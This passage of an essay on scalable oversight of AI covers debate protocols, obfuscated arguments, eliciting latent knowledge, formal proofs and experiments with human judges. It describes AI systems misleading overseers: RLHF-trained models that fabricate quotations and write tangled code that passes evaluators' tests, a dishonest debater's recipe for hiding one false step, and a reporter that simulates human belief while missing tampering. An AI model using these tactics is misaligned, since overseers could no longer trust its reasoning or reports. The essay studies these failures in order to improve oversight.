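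Irving and colleagues generalise this with complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. They replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. If Alice opens the debate in favour of a claim q, she can win exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

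In words, Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she has an answer (x₂), and so on until H rules in her favour. With only x₀, this describes NP, the class of questions whose answers are easy to check. Their theorem concerns the much larger class PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate with polynomially many steps gives the right answer.

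The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Its judge is an algorithm, so fatigue and rhetoric do not affect it. Debaters must also be unable to fake the evidence they reveal, since a debate about how a coin landed is useless if the coin stays hidden. Irving and colleagues present the complexity results only as analogies. They hope that in real debates "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they consider this an empirical question in each setting. In their own small experiment, debaters revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak classifier and raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent.

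Debate doesn't restrict how the systems compute. Irving and colleagues count this as an advantage, because it should keep the debaters about as capable as systems trained without safety measures. But it also means a judge can learn from a debate that 172 is the right count without learning how either system found it.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Bob could expose Alice's false total because he could count the primes in each half himself. The protocol has a serious problem if he can't count them.

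In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between humans about physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step contains the error. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

They give a recipe from formal logic for defending a false claim F in a debate. The debater picks a statement A that is about 50 per cent likely to be true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of the two is false, but someone who is unsure about A can't tell which. If the opponent challenges one of these assertions, X, the debater picks another uncertain statement B and asserts "if B, then X" and "if B implies X, then X". When X is false, exactly one of the new pair is false, and when X is true, both are true.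 Replacing every assertion this way in each round doubles their number but leaves only one false, so after ten rounds the false assertion is one of 1,024.

If one of 1,000 steps is false and a judge has time to check 10, picked at random, the chance of finding the false step is 1 per cent. The judge would have to check 500 steps to have an even chance. In training, the dishonest debater would go undetected 99 times out of 100.

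The odds of catching an error would be much better if the argument needed many errors to mislead. If 100 of the 1,000 steps were false, ten random checks would find at least one of them about 65 per cent of the time. The dangerous long arguments are therefore those in which a single error is enough to make the conclusion wrong.

A judge could refuse to accept any argument of that kind, but honest arguments often have the same form. The opponent of an honest argument can insist that it contains a mistake without being able to say where. Checking a step rarely helps the judge tell the two kinds apart, because every step in the honest argument is correct and almost every step in the dishonest one is too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for some of the physics problems and reached around 30 claims with less than half the argument filled in. To side with the honest debater, the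 judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident about a single claim, which they thought was probably unreasonable.

Some obfuscated arguments look suspicious. An efficient test shows that RSA-2048, a very large number, is composite, but finding its factors is intractable. A dishonest debater could claim that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't say which without knowing something about the factors. The honest debater could at least explain that factoring is much harder than testing for primality, so failing to find an error in the dishonest debater's argument is little evidence that the argument is sound. Barnes and Christiano found no similar reason for suspicion in the physics problems.

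One commenter suggested that the honest debater should start a second debate about whether the opponent's argument is of this suspicious type. But an expert may suspect the argument only because, after solving many physics problems, they sense that this approach makes things messy, and a debate does not handle that kind of knowledge well.

Barnes and Christiano point out that an honest debater may have to argue in a way that doesn't mirror its own reasoning. A mismatch between the two is therefore not a reliable sign of an obfuscated argument. An expert who reached an answer with an intuitive shortcut must either justify the shortcut to a layperson or write out a long derivation that the expert never used. Debate could therefore reward a true conclusion with an unfaithful justification even if it worked well. Its success would support the premise that overseers can tell good reasons from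 bad, but not the premise that the stated reasons produce the answer.

The theoretical guarantee also covers fewer problems if the debaters are themselves limited to polynomial time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that the judge can then trust only answers to problems in a class called MA, roughly those for which someone can write out a whole proof that a checker using random numbers can verify quickly. In that case, the debaters could write out their full arguments for a model to check. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument that is short in a form an AI can judge may be infeasibly long in a form a person can judge.

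### Estimating where the flaw might be

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) change the debate so that the honest challenger doesn't have to find the mistake. Alice, now called the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only assigns each subclaim a probability. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always produce probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the truth, without using much more computation than she does.

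Bob gives every step of Alice's 1,000-step argument a probability of 99.9 per cent. Alice doesn't know which step is false either, so she has no particular estimate to attack. If we treat the steps as independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent, so her argument no longer establishes its conclusion.

Unfortunately, Bob can do the same to a sound argument. Suppose that all 1,000 of Alice's steps are true and that she needs every one. Bob's estimate of 99.9 per cent for each step is too low by only a tenth of a percentage point, so Alice would gain little by challenging it. But multiplying the 1,000 estimates gives a probability of 37 per cent for a conclusion that is certain. If Bob had said 99.99 per cent for each step, the result would be about 90 per cent.

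Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore add a stability condition, which requires that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims not have a large effect on the main claim. In their software example, Alice must supply enough reliable tests to show that the code probably works, even if Bob is unsure about any single test.

The protocol guarantees that an honest prover will beat any estimator if it has a stable way to break the problem into subproblems it can solve. It also guarantees that an honest estimator will win on average against a dishonest prover, with comparable computing effort, even if the argument is unstable and obfuscated. An overseer who uses the protocol therefore doesn't start accepting false claims. The overseer does lose true claims for which every efficient argument is unstable, because the protocol can't distinguish them from false claims with the same kind of argument.

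This is a real advance on safety, at least within the model. The guarantees cover questions whose answer, whether "yes" or "no", has a proof that can be checked with the help of human judgement, which the model assumes is correct. They describe the debaters' best strategies but don't establish that gradient descent would find them. Success also means being right on almost all questions from a given distribution, so a system could meet that standard and still be wrong about a rare catastrophic plan.

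Brown-Cohen and colleagues also don't prove that the truths people care about have stable arguments. They defend the condition as natural, because people should distrust an argument that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgements. That seems right for economic policy, but less so for mathematics and some engineering, where long arguments in which every step must hold are normal. Barnes and Christiano had already guessed that many important decisions have no justification small or robust enough for a judge to verify, and the new protocol doesn't show that they were wrong.

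The paper's history is a small example of how errors can go unnoticed in long arguments. The main theorem in an earlier preprint contained a mistake because the definition of stability used the wrong kind of probability. Three researchers found and fixed it, and later became co-authors.

### Answers people would believe

Debate is meant to draw out what a network has learned by having another system argue with it. Asking the network directly would be simpler, but *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why it is hard to train a network to answer honestly.

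"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a network that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show after a sequence of actions. Planning software then looks for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Suppose the cameras monitor a diamond in a vault. Some actions would protect the diamond, while others would let a thief take it and tamper with the camera so that the footage still shows it in place. The network may represent the tampering internally as part of predicting the footage, in which case it contains the information that the diamond is gone.

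To extract this knowledge, developers could train a second component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions in plain language. They would train it on situations that people understand and reward correct answers. One possible reporter is a direct translator, which puts the predictor's own information about the diamond into words. Another is a human simulator, which predicts what the footage will look like and then what a person watching it would believe.

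| Situation | What a viewer would believe | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes it in full view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it and fakes the footage | Safe | Gone | Safe |

The two reporters disagree only in the last case, where people can't supply a correct label. Both get full marks in every case that people can label, so the reward doesn't favour either, and more data of the same kind doesn't help. If people carelessly label some of the faked cases "safe", the human simulator earns a higher reward than the honest reporter.

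Which reporter develops then depends on something other than reward, such as which one gradient descent can reach more easily. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, Astral Codex Ten's explanation for general readers, describes the outcome as in effect either random or determined by inscrutable reasons.

The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and Xu worked on the problem, offered prizes for proposals that would make training more likely to produce the translator. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, in the hope that a human simulator would ignore most of that state. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how this fails. The simulator can use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possible worlds that fit the footage, so its answers vary a good deal without becoming more honest.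 If simulating a person is much simpler than translating the predictor's state, this trick is also simpler than translating.

None of this proves that training will produce a human simulator. Honest translation might be the easier computation, and ordinary training would then find it. But people can't tell which reporter they have from good answers in cases they can check.

The same argument applies to justifications. A system that reports its real reasons will earn the same reward as one that predicts which reasons the overseer would believe, wherever the overseer can't tell the difference, as in Byrnes's example of the laser limits.

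### Proofs without readers

In mathematics, a weak judge can be sure of a claim without trusting the system that made it. A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so basic that a simple program can check each one. As Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts it, the idea is to "remove expertise and persuasion from the picture". The proof doesn't need to be persuasive if it passes the check and proves the right statement.

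Mathematicians first had this discussion over the four-colour theorem, which holds that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions share a colour. Appel and Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer. They supposed that some map needs five colours and considered the smallest such map. They listed arrangements of regions and showed that this map must contain at least one of them. They then showed that a map containing any of these arrangements could not be the smallest one that needs five colours. This second step required computations far too long for anyone to follow by hand.

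The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem was not a proof in the traditional sense. A mathematician can survey a traditional proof from premises to conclusion, whereas this one relied on the results of a well-designed experiment to fill a gap. The program might contain an error, and even a perfect program wouldn't show why the theorem is true. Secco and Pereira (2017) argue that Wittgenstein's distinction between proofs and experiments dissolves some of these worries, but being convinced that a theorem is true still differs from understanding why it is true, whatever one calls a proof.

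A later formal version, checked by the proof assistant Coq, largely answered the worry about errors, but insight took longer. Thomas's *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* still described the result as not fully understood more than twenty years after the original proof. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) reports that mathematicians have recently gained important new insights into graphs by revisiting the problem, half a century after the original proof.

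AI has made this situation much more common. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a result took on average about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results come with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematics.

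The manuscripts were often hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. Quality varied, and Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile quoted by Infobae, thought the papers he looked at were better than others at citing earlier work. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 more.

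If a result has a Lean proof, a reader who can't understand the manuscript can still be confident that the formal statement is true. But a person who understands the original problem has to confirm that the formal statement expresses it. This is much less work than checking the proofs, but nobody had yet done it when Leech, Fraser and Grietzer reviewed the release four days later in *On mass-produced math* (2026).

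### When the readable proof and the checked proof differ

A valid Lean proof also does not show that the accompanying paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a bad proof of this fact, which factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong, because at x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and the factorisation equals −1. They asked the chatbot to write this argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof with the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might conclude that the original argument was sound.

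In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, and published both a written proof and a Lean version. Bastounis and colleagues found places where the two don't match. In one estimate, the written proof bounds a solution's derivatives up to order m using derivatives of the input up to order m + 4. The closest Lean theorems need order m + 5 because they use a different series. In another place, both the bound and the argument for it differ.

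Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating ambiguous mathematical text faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result concerns the worst case, not how often translations go wrong in practice, but the Navier–Stokes example shows that a written proof and its Lean version can differ in a case that many experts care about.

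This case gives an overseer an unusually clear example of people reading one argument while their confidence in the claim rests on another. Even if the two arguments matched line by line, they would show why the theorem is true without showing how the model found it. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the result families, and Leech and colleagues object to calling these "reasoning traces" because they are compressed accounts of the model's attempts.

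Being assured that a claim is true, understanding why it is true and knowing how a system arrived at it are three different things. Karnofsky's version of the proposal requires assurance that a plan is good, which could in principle come from a checker that nobody can follow. But a formal checker needs a precise statement to check, and nobody has a formal definition of a good company strategy or a safe experiment. In such cases overseers have to rely on reasons they understand.

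Ought's version of the requirement is that people can see both why a conclusion follows and that the system reached it that way. A Lean certificate assures people that the conclusion follows without showing them either of these things. A readable proof shows why the conclusion follows, but not whether the system reached it that way.

People used to gain some understanding by writing formal proofs by hand, because they had to work out why each part held. AI systems now do much of that writing. Quanta Magazine reports that Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in about 13 million lines of code, and that the start-up Axiom Math has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof no human had fully understood. Mathematicians can study such proofs for years after accepting the results, and OpenAI plans to fund workshops for that purpose.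 But an overseer who must understand reasoning before rewarding it has to do so during training, when the system may be producing thousands of arguments a day.

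## Experiments on people who judge explanations

Developers already train language models on the approval of people who spend only minutes on each answer, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a sample of a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to produce more of what the second rates highly. If people approve good reasons and reject bad ones, this should improve the reasons the model gives. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it does.

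### Approval rose and correctness did not

The researchers trained two small models with about seven billion weights each. One answered questions about long passages by picking one of two answers and arguing for it. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other model wrote programs. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups were paid more for correct verdicts.

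| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Approval of wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three training runs. The last column covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so it shows how much more convincing the errors became. In the run in the top row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

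The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so lack of effort doesn't explain the extra mistakes.

Training changed the model's arguments. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which exposed the error. Afterwards it defended the same answer throughout, and the evidence it invented was relevant. To support a wrong answer about open-access publishing, it fabricated quotations with figures for the benefit to national economies, and an evaluator agreed because of the statistics.

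For programming, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest available tests, because evaluators in a pilot had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own. The model learned to write code with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code tested it instead, and it passed their tests. In one example, the trained model's wrong program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The untrained model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

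The models were small, the judges were hurried, and the programming reward was crude. But the flawed rewards do seem to have caused the models to mislead people. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models got more answers right, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. They also tried a detector that reads a network's internal activations. It had identified planted bad behaviour in another model almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance on the models that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training.

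### Explanations for wrong answers

Earlier studies of people who make decisions with AI advice found a similar weakness. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran experiments in which 1,626 people judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from law-school admission tests. They picked questions on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person. On beer reviews, the AI alone scored 84 per cent and people alone scored 82 per cent. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence scored 89 per cent. Those who also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI scored 88 per cent, which was not a significant difference.

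This average combines two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's choice made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For the logic questions, one of the researchers had written a short argument for every option, so the AI's choice came with a competent argument even when it was wrong.

Book reviews were an exception, where explanations improved accuracy by 5 per cent on the reviews the AI got wrong. Most people could see those mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that noticing the mistakes taught them to rely on the AI less.

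Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to check claims that other people had written to fool them. With no help, participants were right 59 per cent of the time. Ten passages from Wikipedia raised this to 73 per cent. An explanation by ChatGPT raised it to 74 per cent and took participants less than half as long as the passages did. But on claims that ChatGPT judged wrongly, people who read its explanation were right only 35 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for people with no help and 54 per cent for people with the passages.

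Si and colleagues then showed people an argument for each side. This raised accuracy to 56 per cent on the claims where the single explanation had been wrong, but lowered it from 87 to 73 per cent where the explanation had been right. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in history for games won. He ranks fifth, but ChatGPT argued for the claim by stating that he ranks third. Anyone can follow that argument, but a reader without the records has no way to find the error.

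People who saw through a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. This is worrying because Wen found that self-contradiction is one of the faults RLHF removed from wrong arguments.

Professional knowledge does not reliably protect people either. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. A biased AI with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias.

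### Explanations that a reader can check

Some explanations do help people catch mistakes. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let someone verify the answer. Suppose an AI claims there is a way through a maze and draws the route. Anyone can quickly trace the route, accept it if it works, and solve the maze themselves if the route runs through a wall. The highlighted words in a beer review show what influenced the AI, but to check its answer, the reader still has to decide whether the review is positive.

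Fok and Weld classified 29 earlier experiments by whether the explanations let people check the AI's answer. In all five experiments where they did, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the combination did not do better. In the remaining three, including Bansal's, it did, but so did people given only the AI's recommendation and a confidence score, without any explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they classified the studies, and whether an explanation allows checking is partly a matter of judgement.

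Fok and Weld argue that whether an explanation is faithful is largely irrelevant to the accuracy of the decision. A route that works is just as good if the AI guessed it. This fits Karnofsky's version of process supervision. Fok and Weld limit their argument to single decisions, and accept that faithful explanations may help people debug a system or predict how it will behave on new cases.

Few decisions are as easy to check as a route through a maze. Even in a maze, it is easy to confirm that a route works but not that none exists, because one route that hits a wall doesn't rule out others. Fok and Weld think that for most tasks, no kind of explanation makes verification easy.

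### Debates in front of human judges

Debate may help a judge who can't check an answer directly. But the theory behind it assumes perfect play, so only experiments can show how well it works with real people.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, gave judges a question about a science-fiction story they weren't allowed to read. Two debaters who had read it defended opposite answers and could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. In the comparison condition, the judge questioned a single adviser, who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Nineteen people, twelve of them from New York University's debate team, took part in 413 sessions, some of which used GPT-4 as debater or adviser. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used similar stories,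 with language models as debaters and 21 judges they had trained and screened. Without help, those judges answered correctly 60 per cent of the time.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people online to judge debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the judges started with a false general belief about the topic, for instance that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed.

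| Study | Advisers or debaters | Accuracy with one adviser | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | 78% | 88% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 58% |

The two rows from Michael's study suggest that the value of an opponent depends on how well the advisers lie. Human advisers who defended the wrong answer deceived their judges 40 per cent of the time. GPT-4 lied so badly that judges were right more often when it was lying (87 per cent) than when it was telling the truth (74 per cent). Khan and colleagues tested this more directly, with AI judges. They generated several drafts of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. This made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser.

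This is some of the best evidence that overseers can tell good reasons from bad, because it shows that pressure to persuade can favour the truth when an equally capable opponent replies. It also suggests why RLHF went wrong in Wen's experiments. Michael and colleagues designed the single adviser as a worst case of RLHF, in which one system tries to persuade a person and nobody contradicts it.

However, the judges in the story experiments could be sure the quotations were real, which is an unusual advantage. Carro's judges had only the debaters' assertions and scored not far above chance. They also had less training and read shorter debates, so the lack of quotations may not explain the whole difference. The debate group had more room to improve than the single-adviser group, since it started at 41 per cent rather than 51 per cent.

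*Confirmation bias* (2025) raises the separate objection that advisers in practice are rarely wrong half the time. In two studies, people who used structured assistance did no better overall than people who freely consulted a strong model. Its authors knew of no published test in which human judges using such a protocol had done better than judges freely consulting a modern frontier model. A debate may therefore protect people against a dishonest adviser but add little when the adviser is usually right.

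Replacing the human judges with AI gives mixed results. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that people who judged debates about COVID-19 were right 70.1 per cent of the time, while AI judges with simulated human profiles were right 78.5 per cent of the time. But in Carro's experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85 to 90 per cent and lowered the accuracy of Gemma, a small open model, from 72 to 48 per cent. An overseer who delegates judging to a weaker model would need to know whether debate will make that model more or less accurate.

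### How well AI systems persuade people

Barnes and Christiano's obfuscated arguments are a danger even to a judge who is immune to rhetoric. Human judges can also be swayed by rhetoric, and AI systems have become very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In one of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after a text chat with an AI system or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. On a scale of 0 to 100, the debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

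The AI systems' advantage seems to come from saying more. Their messages averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters' messages. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The limits also reduced the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75 per cent. Listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

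AI also increased donations to Save the Children from a £1 bonus by about 21p per person, compared with about 7p for professional canvassers. The shifts in opinion mostly faded, with the AI's effect falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. This fading offers an overseer little protection, because training uses the verdict given at the time.

Hackenburg's results are weak evidence of how overseers would judge mathematics. A policy proposal has no correct answer to check against, so a participant whose opinion moved ten points may have had good reason to change it. The participants also had no opponent to point out errors and weren't paid to find them. Someone checking a proof can reject it because one step fails, however many good claims surround that step. The results are more relevant to company strategies and safety plans, where overseers have to weigh many considerations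 and can't test each one.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The model could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, with no consistent advantage for the truth, and people rated it as more informative when it promoted the conspiracy. However, arguments against the theory produced more of the large changes in belief, and later corrections reversed the effect of arguments in favour. Like the debate experiments, this last result suggests that a misled judge can recover if someone presents the other side.

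### The reasons people give for their own choices

A developer who tries to catch bad approvals by asking overseers why they approved may get inaccurate answers, because people can be wrong about the causes of their own choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes shoppers who chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right and only 12 per cent the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in such cases infer a plausible cause from common beliefs about why people choose things, rather than observing the actual cause, so an outsider would often guess the same reasons.

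In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps. Some justified their choice by citing a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The researchers called this choice blindness.

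Both experiments used low-stakes choices between similar options, so people's reasons are probably wrong less often in serious work than these results suggest. A mathematician who rejects a proof can usually point to the step that fails. But overseers who approve something because it seems sensible may not know what persuaded them. Bansal's participants showed a mild version of this when judging beer reviews. Of those who received expert-written explanations adapted to the AI's confidence, 70 per cent found the AI's help useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its confidence, but the first group's decisions were not significantly more accurate.

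### Having to justify a judgement

A requirement to give reasons can make people think better. In *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions* (1983), the psychologist Philip Tetlock gave people the evidence in a criminal case, presenting either the incriminating or the exonerating evidence first. People who didn't have to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they read first, and so did people who learned only after reading the evidence that they would have to justify it. People who learned this before reading the evidence did not show this bias.

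Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the wider research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that people are most likely to think self-critically when they know, before they form an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also care about accuracy, be reasonably well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and be interested in how people reach their judgements rather than in particular outcomes. People who know what the audience thinks tend to move towards its view, and those who have already committed themselves tend to look for ways to defend what they did.

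A later forecasting tournament found a drawback to holding people accountable for their reasoning. Chang, Tetlock and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability for ten months. Those who had to answer for their accuracy made better forecasts than those who had to answer for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But the forecasters who answered for their reasoning shared knowledge more effectively, which helped other people forecast better. Their somewhat lower accuracy resembles the loss of capability that critics of process supervision expect.

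Lerner and Tetlock's conditions are hard to meet when training an AI system. After thousands of rated examples, a network has learned a great deal about what its overseers approve of. It is therefore more like people who adapt their views because they know what their audience wants to hear. Changing the overseers and keeping their standards out of the training data might help, but the network would still learn something about those standards from every reward.

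The conditions are easier to meet for the overseers. Before each review, a developer could tell them that a well-informed colleague will ask how they reached their verdict. The studies of explanations and debates didn't test this. Si's participants had to write down how they decided, and many still trusted wrong explanations, but they didn't have to justify their decisions to anyone.

### When approval is evidence of correctness

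Rewarding a system for human approval can teach it to persuade, even when people approve of correct answers more often than wrong ones. In Si's experiment, people agreed with 87 per cent of the correct explanations and 65 per cent of the wrong ones. A system rewarded for their agreement would gain 22 percentage points by being right. If it couldn't find the right answer, it could gain the same 22 points by making its wrong explanation as convincing as a correct one. In Wen's experiments, persuading people was easier than being right.

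Approval is better evidence when the judge can test a claim against something the persuader doesn't control, such as a genuine quotation or the walls of a maze. The system also must not have learned to pass that test with wrong answers. The programmers in Wen's study could run the code but were still fooled, because training had rewarded programs for passing simple tests much like the ones the programmers wrote.

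Overseers might instead reward only what they feel sure of. In Carro's debates, people were right in 61 per cent of their verdicts overall and in 75 per cent of those they gave with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, but only about 28 per cent of verdicts met that threshold. Michael's judges, who had verified quotations, were right in 88 per cent of the debates in which they were at least 95 per cent sure. Carro and colleagues also combined independent verdicts. Votes weighted by confidence were right 65 per cent of the time, a gain roughly offset by the need for extra judges. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not help.

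Ought's small steps are meant to make every judgement as easy as checking a maze. This should work for questions such as whether a medical study was randomised, but is less likely to work for deciding which step to take next, as with Byrnes's question to the bolt supplier. When an overseer cannot quickly test a proposal, their approval depends mostly on how persuasive it is, unless someone with the same knowledge as the system has a reason to argue against it.

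## Training experiments that reward the reasoning as well as the answer

Mathematics problems are a convenient way to test whether small steps help, because a program can check the final answer and a person can check each line of the solution. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind ran the first comprehensive comparison of process and outcome supervision on a language task. They used a language model with 70 billion weights and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers.

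### Wrong steps behind right answers

The researchers counted two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems the model gets wrong. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems in which human raters found at least one wrong step. Trace errors are the greater worry for an overseer, since anyone who checks only the answers will miss all of them.

For outcome supervision, the researchers showed the model five worked examples and had it write 96 solutions to each training problem. They kept the solutions that ended in the right number, trained the model to imitate those, and repeated the cycle. For process supervision, they trained the model to imitate complete solutions that people had written. At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions to each problem. It then either gave the most common answer or used a reward model, a second network trained to judge solutions,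 to help choose one.

| Training | How the answer was chosen | Wrong answers | Wrong steps behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
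| Imitation of human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

In the top two rows, the outcome-supervised model got nearly as many answers right as the model that imitated people, although it had learned from little more than the final answer to each problem. But about one in five of its right answers came from reasoning with a faulty step, compared with about one in nine for the other model. For example, one problem asks how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The outcome-supervised model worked out that he uses six a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and multiplied six by two to get the right answer.

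The trace error rates are rough, because the raters checked only 200 problems per model and often disagreed. The rates are 7.9 and 4.8 per cent if a step counts as wrong only when both raters rejected it, and 31.7 and 18.0 per cent if one rater's rejection is enough. The top two rows also compare training with a reward to training on a set of examples, since the second model's own reasoning was never scored during training.

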